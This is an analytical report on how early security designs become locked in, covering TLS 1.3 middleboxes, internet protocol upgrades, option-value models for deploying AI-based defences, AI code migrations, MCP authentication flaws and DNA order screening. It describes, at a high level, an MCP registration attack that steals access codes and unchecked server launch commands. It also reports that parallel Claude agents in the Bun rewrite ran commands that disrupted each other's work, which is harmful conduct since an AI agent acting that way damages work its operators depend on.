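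*Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues* (Rescorla, 2017) set out the two options engineers had in October 2017. Browsers could again retry with TLS 1.2 after a failure, or the designers could adapt TLS 1.3 until the middleboxes accepted it. The rate of additional failures ranged from almost zero at Facebook to about 1.5% in Firefox and 3.4% in Chrome, partly because the companies measured failures differently and had different users.

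The designers chose to disguise the new protocol. The IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, describes the steps:

1. The browser includes a session number, which earlier versions used to resume a previous connection and TLS 1.3 does not need.
2. The server sends a dummy message announcing a change of encryption, which the browser ignores.
3. The browser sends a similar dummy message, which the server ignores.

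To a middlebox, the exchange then looks like a browser resuming an earlier TLS 1.2 session. The changes do not affect the encryption. The table shows the share of connections that failed in different trials.

| Trial | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 without the disguise | TLS 1.3 with the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox and Cloudflare, early 2017 | 2.2% | 3.9% | Not tested |
| Chrome and Gmail, early 2017 | 1.7% | 7.7% | Not tested |
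| Chrome, later in 2017 | 1.4% | Not tested | 1.2% |
| Firefox, November and December 2017 | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

The last trial is the most informative because every browser tried all three versions. *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) reports results from about 161,000 users. Each browser made five attempts with each version, in random order, and the researchers counted a version as working if any attempt succeeded. They found no statistically significant difference between TLS 1.2 and the disguised TLS 1.3. The trial covered only people using a test version of Firefox set to American English, so it did not represent all Firefox users.

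Developers at Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, credited the early trials with exposing the problem: "we would not have learned of the buggy middleboxes otherwise." They could undo the change because they had released it gradually and kept a way to switch it off remotely.

Some devices still caused trouble. *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2017) describes how Google bought a Canon printer and a Cisco inspection device to reproduce faults that users had reported. The printer used software that already used one of TLS 1.3's field numbers for something else. The Cisco device removed some fields it did not recognise from the browser's message but passed on others, so the server treated the sender as a browser that supported TLS 1.3.

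When Chrome released the final version of TLS 1.3 in October 2018, it had to leave out one of the new protections for a while. TLS 1.3 servers hide a signal in a random number to warn browsers that somebody may be forcing a connection onto an older version. Devices from Cisco and Palo Alto Networks copied this number from one connection to another, so legitimate connections looked like attacks. *TLS 1.3 updates from Chrome* (Benjamin, 2018) reports that Google told Cisco about the fault in December 2017 and Cisco released a fix the following August, but Chrome still had to disable the check. Chrome kept another protection against the same attack.

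About 20 months passed between Chrome's first broad trial and the final release. Some of that delay came from the unfinished standard, but Chromium's developers described middleboxes as essentially the last obstacle. Once the disguise worked, TLS 1.3 spread quickly. It carried roughly a fifth of web connections 15 months after publication, whereas TLS 1.2 had needed more than five years and serious attacks on its predecessors. A few companies ran both popular browsers or apps and many servers, so they could upgrade both ends of a connection without any action from users.

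The IETF kept the disguise when it reissued the standard in 2026. This workaround is now part of the new protocol, even where the devices that made it necessary are gone.

AI-based defences could block their successors in the same way. A network monitor that learned what normal traffic looked like in 2026 may treat an unfamiliar message from a better defence as an attack. The agency that owns both systems can discover this by running the new one on part of its network first, but it may not control the monitors at the hospitals and companies it exchanges data with.

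### Upgrades that took decades

Early use of the internet quickly revealed that its protocols did too little to guard against misuse. In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. Around the same time, the researcher Steve Bellovin described how an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer because nothing checked the sender's address. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) traces what happened to later improvements, as a warning to people who design protocols for AI agents. Its adoption figures are from 2026 unless the table gives another year.

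| Upgrade | What it does | Year of standard | Adoption | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website | 2000 | Half of the most popular sites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017. HTTPS is now widespread | Certificates cost money and were hard to install |
| IPv6 | Provides far more internet addresses than IPv4 | 1998 | About 50% of users | It is not compatible with IPv4 |
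| DNSSEC | Lets a computer check that the address it received for a website name is genuine | 2005 | Below 10% | Each participant gains little until others take part |
| RPKI | Lets a network check who has the right to announce a route to an address | 2012 | About 50% coverage | Many separate organisations have to act |

IPv6 is mainly a response to a shortage of addresses, so its slow adoption is better evidence about incompatible replacements than about security. A network that adopted it early still had to support IPv4 to reach everybody else, so it paid for two systems and got little in return.

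All the technical pieces of HTTPS existed by 2000, but at first it was mostly limited to financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it. To adopt it, other website owners had to buy a certificate and follow a complicated procedure, and they lost little by leaving their pages unencrypted. Bucknall and colleagues identify three changes that made HTTPS widespread. Let's Encrypt offered free certificates and automated much of the work, browsers began to warn visitors about unencrypted pages, and the US government required federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. These changes came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

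The same measures would probably do less for DNSSEC. A website that adopts HTTPS immediately protects its visitors, because their browsers already support it. DNSSEC helps only if the website's owner signs its address records and the service that looks up the address for the visitor checks the signature. Owners have little reason to sign records that few services check, and services have little reason to check when few owners sign. A free tool makes adoption easier for both but doesn't give either a reason to go first. The same network effect can hold back a shared alert system for DNA companies.

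### A switch in one day and a design that came too late

Replacement was much faster while the internet was small. The ARPANET, the American research network that grew into the internet, originally used a protocol called NCP. Its designers had assumed a single, uniform network, so it could not handle the radio and satellite networks that the Defense Department's research agency wanted to connect. These networks lost data more often and handled packets of different sizes, and experience with them showed what a replacement would need.

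TCP/IP, a pair of protocols that still carries most internet traffic, replaced NCP. Its specifications appeared in September 1981, and the network's managers permanently switched off NCP 16 months later, on 1 January 1983. IPv6, which replaces part of TCP/IP, has reached only about half of users in 28 years.

The ARPANET connected only a few hundred computers, and the one government department that paid for it could turn off the old protocol. It is hard to tell whether the small size or the central control mattered more. An AI-based defence inside one agency can meet both conditions, and the agency can set a date for switching off its first scanner and give its teams time to prepare. These conditions will not last long if other agencies connect their own systems to the defence.

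The switch to TCP/IP solved the problem that early use had exposed by then, which was how to connect different kinds of network, but it did not make the network secure. Dishonest users became a serious problem only later, when there were far more computers to change.

The other way to avoid being stuck with an early design is to finish a better one before anyone depends on it. International standards bodies tried this in the 1980s with Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of network protocols supported by European governments and manufacturers such as IBM. The committees wrote detailed specifications before working versions existed, and had to reconcile so many interests that the protocols were complex and hard to implement. Meanwhile, TCP/IP's developers insisted on working software and revised their specifications as they used it.

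By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were arranging their own work by email sent over TCP/IP. Governments dropped their requirements to use OSI, and it practically disappeared as a complete system. One part, the format of the digital certificates that websites use for HTTPS, is still essential.

OSI's failure supports early deployment, but there are two possible explanations for it. TCP/IP may have won because its designers learned from real use, while OSI's committees were guessing. It may also have won because universities had already installed it, which would have given it an advantage even over a better design. Both probably played a part. Either way, while an organisation waits for a perfect defence, everybody else may standardise on an imperfect one.

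### Delays that stronger AI could shorten

AI built none of these replacements, so their timetables are a poor forecast for a defence that a stronger model designs. However, designing a replacement usually took less time than getting people to adopt it. WPA2 appeared three years after cryptographers broke WEP, but some people were still using WEP more than a decade later. AES took less than five years to develop, and HTTPS was ready for use long before most sites adopted it. A model that designed each replacement in a week would have made it available sooner, but people would not necessarily have adopted it any faster.

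AI could speed up some of the later work too. A coding agent can install certificates on thousands of websites, rewrite old software or test inspection devices against a protocol that nobody has released yet. But it could not have made a 1999 Wi-Fi chip powerful enough for AES, or forced people to update their printers even after the manufacturer wrote a fix. Benjamin said in 2017 that few people install new printer software.

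Faster design could leave slow organisations further behind, and slow certification can do the same. TJX took two years just to change the encryption in its shops.

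## Calculating whether to deploy, run a pilot or wait

An agency can weigh early protection against the risk of lock-in with a method that economists first developed for decisions about forests and roads.

### The value of keeping a choice open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) study decisions that cannot be undone. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would permanently destroy public forests. A planner who waits can still build the road later, and may know more by then about what the forests are worth. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping such a choice open.

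Suppose a hospital network is considering an AI-based monitor that would be built too deeply into its systems to ever remove. The monitor would bring a net benefit of 5 before stronger AI arrives. After that, it is equally likely to work well with the new AI, for a gain of 40, or to interfere with it, for a loss of 30. Building the monitor now is therefore worth 5 + 20 − 15 = 10 on average. If the network waits until it knows which outcome to expect, it will build the monitor only if it would work well with the new AI. Waiting is worth half of 40, or 20, on average, so it is the better choice.

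Waiting is worth 20 because the network can decide against the monitor once it knows the answer. A planner who worked only with averages would miss this and value a monitor built later at 20 − 15 = 5, so building now, at 10, would wrongly seem better. The option value is the difference between 20 and 5, which is 15. Henry proved that planning with averages leads people to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have made this mistake.

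An irreversible decision can still be right. If the monitor produced a benefit of 20 before stronger AI arrived, building it now would be worth 25, while waiting would still be worth 20. Waiting has no option value if the network can remove the monitor for free, or if it would learn nothing by waiting.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, adds two cautions. First, waiting can do lasting damage, as it does with global warming. Similarly, a hospital that waits for a better monitor cannot undo a theft of patient records that happens in the meantime. Second, option value may matter less than the ordinary estimates of costs and benefits. The chapter cites research on forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but had much less effect on the decision than correctly valuing the forests' other benefits. An agency that badly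 misjudges how much protection a defence gives may likewise make a worse mistake than one that ignores option value.

### Information that only users can supply

In the monitor example, the network learns the answer just by waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning, because the information does not depend on going ahead with the project. A biologist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants while the forest is still standing. But an oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann call this dependent learning, and it strengthens the case for doing at least part of the project.

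The right size for that part depends on how much people learn from each extra step. If one well reveals everything, the company should drill one and then stop to think. If each well reveals something, but less than the one before, a medium-sized programme may be best. For a code scanner, a few teams may be enough to show how quickly reviewers grow careless.

Somebody still has to deploy first. In *Herd behavior, the "Penguin effect", and the suppression of informational diffusion*, Choi (1994) modelled users who choose in turn between two technologies and cannot switch later. A technology's value is unknown until someone uses it, which reveals the value to everyone. Both technologies also have network effects.

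For example, suppose three agencies choose between two alert systems, and each system is worth 2 more to an agency for every other agency that uses it. The first agency has chosen system A, which turned out to be worth 10. Nobody has tried system B, which is equally likely to be worth 24 or nothing.

- If the second agency chooses A, the third will too, and all three get 14.
- If the second agency chooses B and it is good, the third follows, and both get 26.
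- If the second agency chooses B and it is bad, the third joins the first on A, and the second is left alone with nothing.

The second agency would get 13 on average from B, so it chooses A. But the three agencies together would get 43 on average if it tried B, compared with 42 if it chose A. The agency that produces the information bears the risk of being stranded, while the third agency gets much of the benefit.

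Choi suggests that a standards committee could help by committing everyone to one technology in advance, so the first user cannot be stranded. However, this works by stopping later users from acting on what the first one learns, so they all have to use the technology even if it turns out to be bad.

Early users can also commit to a technology sooner than would be best for society. This happens in Choi's *Irreversible Choice of Uncertain Technologies with Network Externalities* (1994), which models technologies that change over time. An agency that commits early leaves later agencies to choose between joining it and using something better on their own, and it has no reason to take their loss into account.

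Suppliers may hurry to launch a product for reasons of their own. Mason and Weeds (2003) show in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* that when being first brings an advantage, the value of waiting shrinks and may disappear. A supplier's rush is therefore poor evidence that buyers should hurry too.

### A two-period formula

A simple formula can combine the value of early protection, the lessons from use and the risk of getting stuck. It divides time into the periods before and after stronger AI makes a better defence available.

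| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *b* | Protection from the early defence during the first period | 10 |
| *c* | Its cost during the first period, including staff time and false alarms | 8 |
| *L* | Value of its lessons to the replacement | 30 |
| *S* | Switching cost | 10 |
| *p* | Chance that the agency gets stuck with the early defence | To be judged |
| *VB* | Value of the new system in the second period | 100 |
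| *VA* | Value of the old system in the second period | 40 |

An agency that waits gets nothing in the first period and *VB* in the second. An agency that deploys now gets *b* − *c* in the first period. If it later manages to switch, it gets the new system and the benefit of its lessons, but pays the switching cost, which makes *VB* + *L* − *S*. If it gets stuck, it has only *VA*. Weighting these two outcomes by their chances, and subtracting the *VB* that it would have had by waiting, gives the gain from deploying now:

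gain = (*b* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(*L* − *S*) − *p*(*VB* − *VA*)

The first part is the net benefit of the early defence before anything better exists. The second is the value of the lessons minus the cost of switching, which the agency gets only if it switches. The third is the expected loss from missing the better system.

An agency would have to replace the example values with its own estimates. Suppose one unit is $100,000 and an agency has a 10% chance of a $20 million breach before stronger AI arrives. If the early defence would halve that chance, its protection is worth $1 million, so *b* is 10.

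With the values in the table, the gain is

2 + 20(1 − *p*) − 60*p* = 22 − 80*p*

Deploying now is better than waiting if *p*, the chance of getting stuck, is below 22/80, or 0.275. The agency gains 14 if *p* is 10% and loses 10 if it is 40%.

Nobody can measure *p* precisely, but the agency only has to judge whether it is clearly above or below 0.275. It can make a rough estimate using the earlier questions about how likely a design is to stick. If the answers only narrow *p* to between 0.1 and 0.4, the calculation does not settle the decision, and the agency should look for a plan that is harder to get stuck with.

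The result also depends heavily on *L*, which is easy to exaggerate. If the lessons were worth 10 instead of 30, they would only just cover the switching cost, and the break-even chance would fall to about 3%. The agency should leave out anything it could have learned from a test bench or somebody else's published results, and anything that stronger AI could easily work out for itself. Forethought suggests that people who build early tools concentrate on areas that AI will automate slowly, such as work that involves human input. A lesson about how the agency's own reviewers behave would therefore count.

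### A pilot, and a threat that arrives first

The agency could also deploy the defence on a small part of its systems. Suppose a pilot protects a tenth as much as full deployment (*b* = 1), costs 1, and would cost 1 to replace. It still teaches most of the lessons (*L* = 20). The chance of getting stuck is only 2%. The gain is then

0 + 0.98 × 19 − 0.02 × 60 = 17.4

Full deployment gains 14 if the chance of getting stuck is 10%, so the pilot is better, even though the pilot's protection barely covers its cost. The pilot would still be better if its lessons were worth 17 instead of 20. Full deployment would be better only if the agency could reduce its own chance of getting stuck to below about 6%.

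This calculation slightly understates the pilot's value because it assumes that if the pilot sticks, the whole agency loses the better system. That might happen if managers required everyone to use the pilot's set-up. If only the pilot teams got stuck with it, the loss would be much smaller.

The next table adds a plan to cover half the agency's systems, with values between those for a pilot and full deployment. The last column shows the gain if a serious threat is likely to arrive before the stronger AI does. On the earlier scale, the chance of the $20 million breach rises from 10% to 60%, which makes protection worth six times as much.

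| Plan | *b* | *c* | *L* | *S* | *p* | Gain | Gain if the threat arrives first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.02 | 17.4 | 22.4 |
| Half the systems | 5 | 4 | 27 | 5 | 0.05 | 18.9 | 43.9 |
| All the systems | 10 | 8 | 30 | 10 | 0.10 | 14.0 | 64.0 |

In the ordinary case, covering half the systems is slightly better than a pilot, but the difference is too small to trust because the numbers are invented. Both are better than covering everything, because covering the second half adds few lessons and doubles the chance of getting stuck.

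Full deployment is clearly best if the threat arrives first. With *b* = 60, its gain is 72 − 80*p*, so it beats waiting unless the chance of getting stuck is above 90%. The protection is worth 52 after subtracting its cost, which almost makes up for the 60 the agency would lose if it got stuck with the old system. A pilot would leave nine-tenths of the systems exposed while the agency learned.

An agency should therefore ask when the threat is likely to arrive as well as how serious it is. A threat that arrives after the better defence is available is no reason to deploy the early one. The agency could also deploy the early defence on every system that attackers can already reach, and run a pilot on the rest.

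### Whether AI makes replacement cheap

A switching cost of 10 may seem too high now that coding agents can rewrite software so quickly. Jarred Sumner used AI to rewrite Bun, his tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that cause crashes and security flaws. Commenting on the rewrite in May 2026, the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto said that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" but increasingly are not (quoted in Willison, 2026).

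There are published figures for several projects involving this kind of work. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers enlarged ID numbers throughout Google's code because the 32-bit format was running out of numbers. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) covers this and other Google projects, including moving old test files to a newer testing library. Kling (2026) reports moving part of the web browser Ladybird to Rust, and The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* gives figures for Bun. Two case studies were published in August 2026. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* describes replacing an old system's features, and *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* describes changing the basic design of a live-streaming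 program.

| Migration | Size | Time with AI | Estimate without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ID numbers | 39 kinds of ID, 595 code changes | 12 months | About twice as long |
| Google's test files | 5,359 files, over 149,000 lines | 3 months | None given |
| Ladybird's JavaScript engine (part) | About 25,000 lines of Rust | 2 weeks | Several months |
| Bun | Over a million lines written | 11 days, with $165,000 in AI fees | About a year for a team |
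| Features of an old system | 331 instructions | 5 minutes and $4.19 per feature on average | None given |
| Live-streaming program | 189 files in a codebase of 717,000 lines | 3 days | None given |

The estimates in the last column come from the people who did the work, and developers can misjudge how much time AI saves them. Schieferdecker cites a randomised trial of earlier coding tools in which developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. An error of that size could greatly change the Google figure but could not explain the difference between 11 days and a year.

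The AI also made mistakes. At Google, people wrote about a quarter of the changes to ID numbers themselves and corrected or added to many of the others. The model sometimes only reformatted a file, added a comment or changed something irrelevant. It did better with the test files, where about 87% of the code it wrote went in unchanged. During the Bun rewrite, 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and some ran commands that interfered with the others' unfinished work. Sumner had to ban those commands, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

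Mistakes in AI-written code can persist. Schieferdecker cites an analysis of about 304,000 AI-written changes to public software projects, which found that the changes had introduced roughly 485,000 problems. Most were signs of untidy design rather than bugs, but about a quarter of the problems the researchers tracked were still in the latest version of the code. These figures suggest that an agency should include some later repairs in its switching cost, though they don't show whether human programmers would have done better.

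Bun and Ladybird also had unusually good ways to check the result. Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the old and new versions, and they contained a million checks (Willison, 2026). Kling required the old and new versions of Ladybird's engine to produce byte-for-byte identical output.

An agency can use the same method for the software that connects a scanner to its databases, because this software should do exactly what it did before. The method does not work for the scanner itself, because the agency is replacing it to get different answers. A new scanner whose output matched the old one's would be no better.

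At Google, people became the bottleneck. Nikolov and colleagues limited how many changes to the test files the AI produced each week to avoid overwhelming the engineers who reviewed them. The work on ID numbers needed 306 reviewers from 149 teams. For the two largest sets of changes, engineers also had to release the new code slowly and watch for harm. Ziftci and colleagues write that their system did not help with this step.

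*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review is no longer worthwhile because AI reviewers now catch nearly everything a person would. The change to the live-streaming program offers some support, since no person reviewed its code. Instead, the AI checked its work against a detailed written specification that it could not alter. But this was a single case, chosen to stress-test the method.

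If AI makes code cheaper and cuts the switching cost from 10 to 2, the gain from full deployment becomes 30 − 88*p*, and the break-even chance rises from 0.275 to about 0.34. Free switching would raise it only to about 0.36. Cheaper code helps only an agency that is able to switch, because a stuck agency loses the better system whatever the code costs.

Cheap code can make more difference to how widely an agency should deploy. If switching costs fall by 80% for every plan in the earlier table, full deployment gains 21.2 in the ordinary case, overtaking the pilot's 18.2. Covering half the systems is still slightly better than either, at 22.7.

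AI can also lower *p* if old code is holding the agency back. Nikolov and colleagues report that Google finished some migrations that had stalled for years. Suppose an agency puts its chance of getting stuck at 30%, and a third of that comes from old software that nobody has time to rewrite. If AI removes this part, the chance falls to 20%, and with a switching cost of 2, the gain from full deployment rises from 3.6 to 12.4. The remaining 20% comes from coordination, certification and trust, which making code easier to write does not change.

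### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes the agency knows when the better system will arrive. If it arrives late, the early defence protects the agency for longer. Suppose the first period lasts twice as long, so *b* doubles to 20, while *c* rises only to 12 because the agency sets the defence up only once. The break-even chance then rises from 0.275 to 0.35. An agency that is unsure of the date can calculate the gain for both an early and a late arrival and see whether the decision changes.

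It also leaves out the effect on other organisations. In the earlier table, *p* grows as one agency covers more of its own systems, but it can also grow as more agencies join. With the original values, an agency loses 0.8 for each extra percentage point of *p*. If one agency's decision to deploy makes 20 others one point more likely to get stuck, they lose 16 in total, more than the 14 the first agency gains. A government department that approves such decisions should count both figures, although the agency itself has little reason to.

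Lessons spread too, which gives each agency a reason to let another go first. Suppose a second agency is about to deploy the same defence and will publish lessons worth 20 to each agency. An agency that waits gets those lessons without deploying, so its gain from deploying falls to 2 − 80*p*, and the break-even chance drops to 2.5%. If every agency reasons this way, none deploys and there are no lessons to share. A government can avoid this by paying for one agency's pilot, on condition that it publishes the results. If ten other agencies can each use lessons worth 20, the pilot is worth up to 200 more to the government than to the agency that runs it. The true figure will be lower, because some lessons apply only to the agency that learned them.

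Finally, attackers will look for ways around a defence once it is in use. If this halves the protection in the first period, *b* falls to 5 and the break-even chance to about 0.21. Attackers will also have stronger AI in the second period, so an old defence may be worth much less then than it seems today. If *VA* is 10 instead of 40, and *b* is still 10, the break-even chance is 0.2. If both happen, the chance is about 0.15. An agency that expects determined attackers should demand more protection from an early defence before deploying it, and worry more about being unable to replace it.

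## Deciding what to standardise now and what to leave open

An agency that runs a defence alone can change its formats whenever it likes. Once other organisations connect to the defence, they all have to agree on some things, such as how systems identify themselves and what a warning contains. Agreeing too early may leave them with a poor design that is hard to change, but if they wait, each organisation will develop its own practice, often an insecure one, which a later standard will have to replace.

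The early internet suffered because people waited too long to secure it. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, so people knew about the danger while the network was still small. They argue that by the early 2000s the opportunity to secure the internet's foundations had passed.

Organisations can start by standardising only the parts of a defence they must agree on, and leave the rest open for stronger AI to improve.

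### Standards for results and standards for designs

A performance standard specifies the result a system must achieve, while a design standard specifies how engineers must build it. For example, a performance standard might require a code scanner to find at least 80% of the flaws in a test set, while a design standard might require engineers to run a particular fuzzer for 24 hours on every release.

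A performance standard lets users adopt a better method without waiting for a rule change. But somebody has to measure the result, and suppliers will build for whatever test they face, as the teams in the AI Cyber Challenge did. A design standard is easier to check and tells a small organisation exactly what to do, but it can keep everyone using whatever method was best when a committee wrote it.

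Some parts of a system need a design standard because they have to match. DES specified a 56-bit key, so nobody could use a longer one and still follow the standard. A rule that required only "encryption that would take an attacker a century to break" would have allowed longer keys, but two banks could have met it with different ciphers and been unable to read each other's messages.

Regulators can also combine performance standards with prescribed designs. Many building codes state the result a building must achieve and describe one design that automatically qualifies. A small firm can copy that design, and a firm with a better idea can prove that it works. But if proof is expensive, nearly every firm will copy the approved design, and the performance standard will make little difference.

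### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared format for connecting AI agents to outside tools, such as a calendar, a customer database or a code scanner. Without it, developers may have to write a separate connection for each combination of agent and tool. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it in March 2025.

Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, by February 2026. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers. In its July 2026 release announcement, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

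The first version of MCP did not require servers to check who was connecting, because the protocol began as a way to reach tools on the user's own computer. In March 2025 it gained an optional way to do this check, based on OAuth, a protocol that lets people give one program access to their account in another without sharing a password. OAuth requires the service to identify the program requesting access. Developers often register a program with a service by hand, but that would not work for thousands of agents connecting to thousands of servers with no prior relationship.

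MCP therefore relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which a program registers itself when it first connects. The program supplies its name and a return address, to which the server later sends a code that gives access to the user's account. The server's developer has to make sure these details are genuine. According to Bucknall and colleagues, critics thought this was too much to expect of developers, who often lacked the expertise.

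*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the public internet. About 41% let anyone use their tools without authentication. Of these, most that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

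The researchers then tested 119 servers that used OAuth. All had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had a flaw in dynamic registration. For example, some servers let an anonymous program register any return address. An attacker could register their own address, trick a user into approving a request, and receive the access code there.

The 96.6% figure covers only MCP servers that offered dynamic registration, because the researchers could not automate the process for the others. They also had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may be better protected. The figure shows that developers who used this method nearly always made a mistake with it, but not whether they would have done better with another.

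In November 2025, six months before that study appeared, a new version of MCP gave preference to a different method, Client ID Metadata Documents. A program's developer publishes a short file at a web address they control, and the address serves as the program's identity. The server fetches the file and checks the return address against it. An attacker can publish a file too, but not at somebody else's address. According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a program with this kind of identity also doesn't have to register again, as one with an old registration does, if a service changes the system that grants access.

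MCP kept dynamic registration as a fallback so that older software would still work. But attackers choose how they register, so a server that accepts the old method remains exposed to the old weakness even if every legitimate program uses the new one.

In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deprecated dynamic registration, meaning that new software should not use it. They plan to remove it but have not said when. MCP's rules require them to give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature, and any replacement must already be in force when the notice begins. Dynamic registration will therefore last until at least July 2027, more than two years after its introduction.

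The July release also shows that MCP can still change. It removed the exchange of messages that used to open every connection, so some developers had to rewrite their software. The four main software kits supported the new version the day it came out, so developers who use them did not have to do all the work themselves.

### The launch fix that Anthropic declined

Some MCP servers run on the user's own computer, where the agent starts them with a command from a configuration file. In April 2026 the security company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who can alter the configuration may be able to run a program of their choice. Tom's Hardware reports that OX's researchers ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers.

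OX Security proposed that agents should launch only commands on an approved list, or only verified servers that come with a manifest, a file describing the server. Anthropic declined. Bucknall and colleagues report that it replied that this was not a vulnerability in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because the protocol's trust model assumes that the configuration is trustworthy. The developer of each application is responsible for protecting its configuration. Similarly, MCP's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it.

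This argument is reasonable for someone installing a tool on their own laptop, since installing any program carries a similar risk. It is weaker for a web platform that lets customers edit the configuration and then runs the command on its own machines. Developers of such platforms may not realise that they are responsible for the check, and each has to write it separately.

Compatibility would have been a serious obstacle, though it was not the reason Anthropic gave. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the manifest rule would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server authors would have had to publish manifests, and agent developers would have had to enforce them. In November 2024 the rule would have inconvenienced almost nobody. The maintainers could still introduce it gradually, by requiring manifests from new servers, warning users about old ones and setting a date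 after which old ones no longer start.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions exist for MCP to develop a lasting security problem, because as the protocol grows, each improvement requires more people to change their software. They do not claim to have shown that MCP already has such a problem.

### Screening DNA orders

Many companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders by comparing each sequence with a database of known pathogens and toxins. If an order closely resembles an entry, the software flags it so that staff can investigate the sequence and the customer. This method measures resemblance, although the danger depends on what the DNA can do.

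AI has made this difference more important. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested whether screening software would recognise AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins. The software missed thousands of them. The study used only computer simulations, so it did not show that the proteins would function.

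The researchers kept the finding quiet while they worked with others in the field on a fix. Over ten months, they developed a patch that went to DNA companies around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested four patched screening tools on harder cases. Two did well without further changes, and updated versions of the other two improved. Laboratory work with harmless proteins also suggested that the AI design tools tested so far may not be good enough to design a working protein that the patched screening tools miss.

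However, the researchers expect matching to become less effective as design tools improve. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts the same for the screening system it describes. The likely successor is software that predicts what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, which are the easiest case, and moving to more complex functions later. Wittmann and colleagues say no such tool is ready for operational use.

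DNA companies therefore have to use a method that its own developers expect to become outdated. The patch could spread within months, probably in part because it changed only the software behind the screening step. Customers could keep ordering as before. If a law had required companies to use the original matching algorithm, regulators would have had to change the law first.

### What the screening rules prescribe

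American rules on screening have changed several times. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and in 2024 a White House framework made screening a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) was still asking whether they had done so.

The new policy came out on 5 November 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) describes its main requirements. Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and screen orders of 50 base pairs or more. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days. They do not cover researchers without federal funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone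 else?* (2026) argues that Congress should close this gap.

The table compares these rules with other recent standards and proposals.

| Rule, standard or proposal | What it specifies | Method or result |
|---|---|---|
| US framework, 2024 | Tools should detect dangerous sequences of 200 nucleotides or more, falling to 50 by October 2026 | Mostly a result |
| US policy, November 2026 | Approved suppliers, customer checks, and screening from 50 base pairs | Steps to carry out |
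| Screening efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand | Comparison of orders with sequences from known pathogens | Closer to a method |
| NIST's benchmarks for screening tools | What a tool is able to detect | A result |
| Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030 | 90% of DNA companies identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests | A result, but only a goal |
| MCP, July 2026 | The format of messages and the ways to register | A method |

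*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* criticises governments' efforts, including American ones, for relying on lists of known pathogens. None of the requirements 王 reports names an algorithm, but a rule can still favour one method. If officials define a dangerous sequence as one that resembles an entry on a list, software that predicts what a sequence does may get no credit for finding a danger that is not on the list.

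The 2024 framework handled one foreseeable change well by announcing the stricter length limit more than two years before it was due to apply, so suppliers knew what to aim for. By 2025, all four tools that Wittmann and colleagues tested could already meet the limit for natural sequences. The framework may not have caused this, but such a timetable lets a standard become stricter without new negotiations.

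Machines already in laboratories are harder to deal with. The November policy covers only new machines, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy old ones back. Owners may keep an old machine for years, as they did with early Wi-Fi devices, so the most urgent thing to standardise in hardware is the ability to receive updates. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework asked manufacturers to build screening into their machines and to check sequences against regularly updated databases.

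### Choosing a test that measures the right thing

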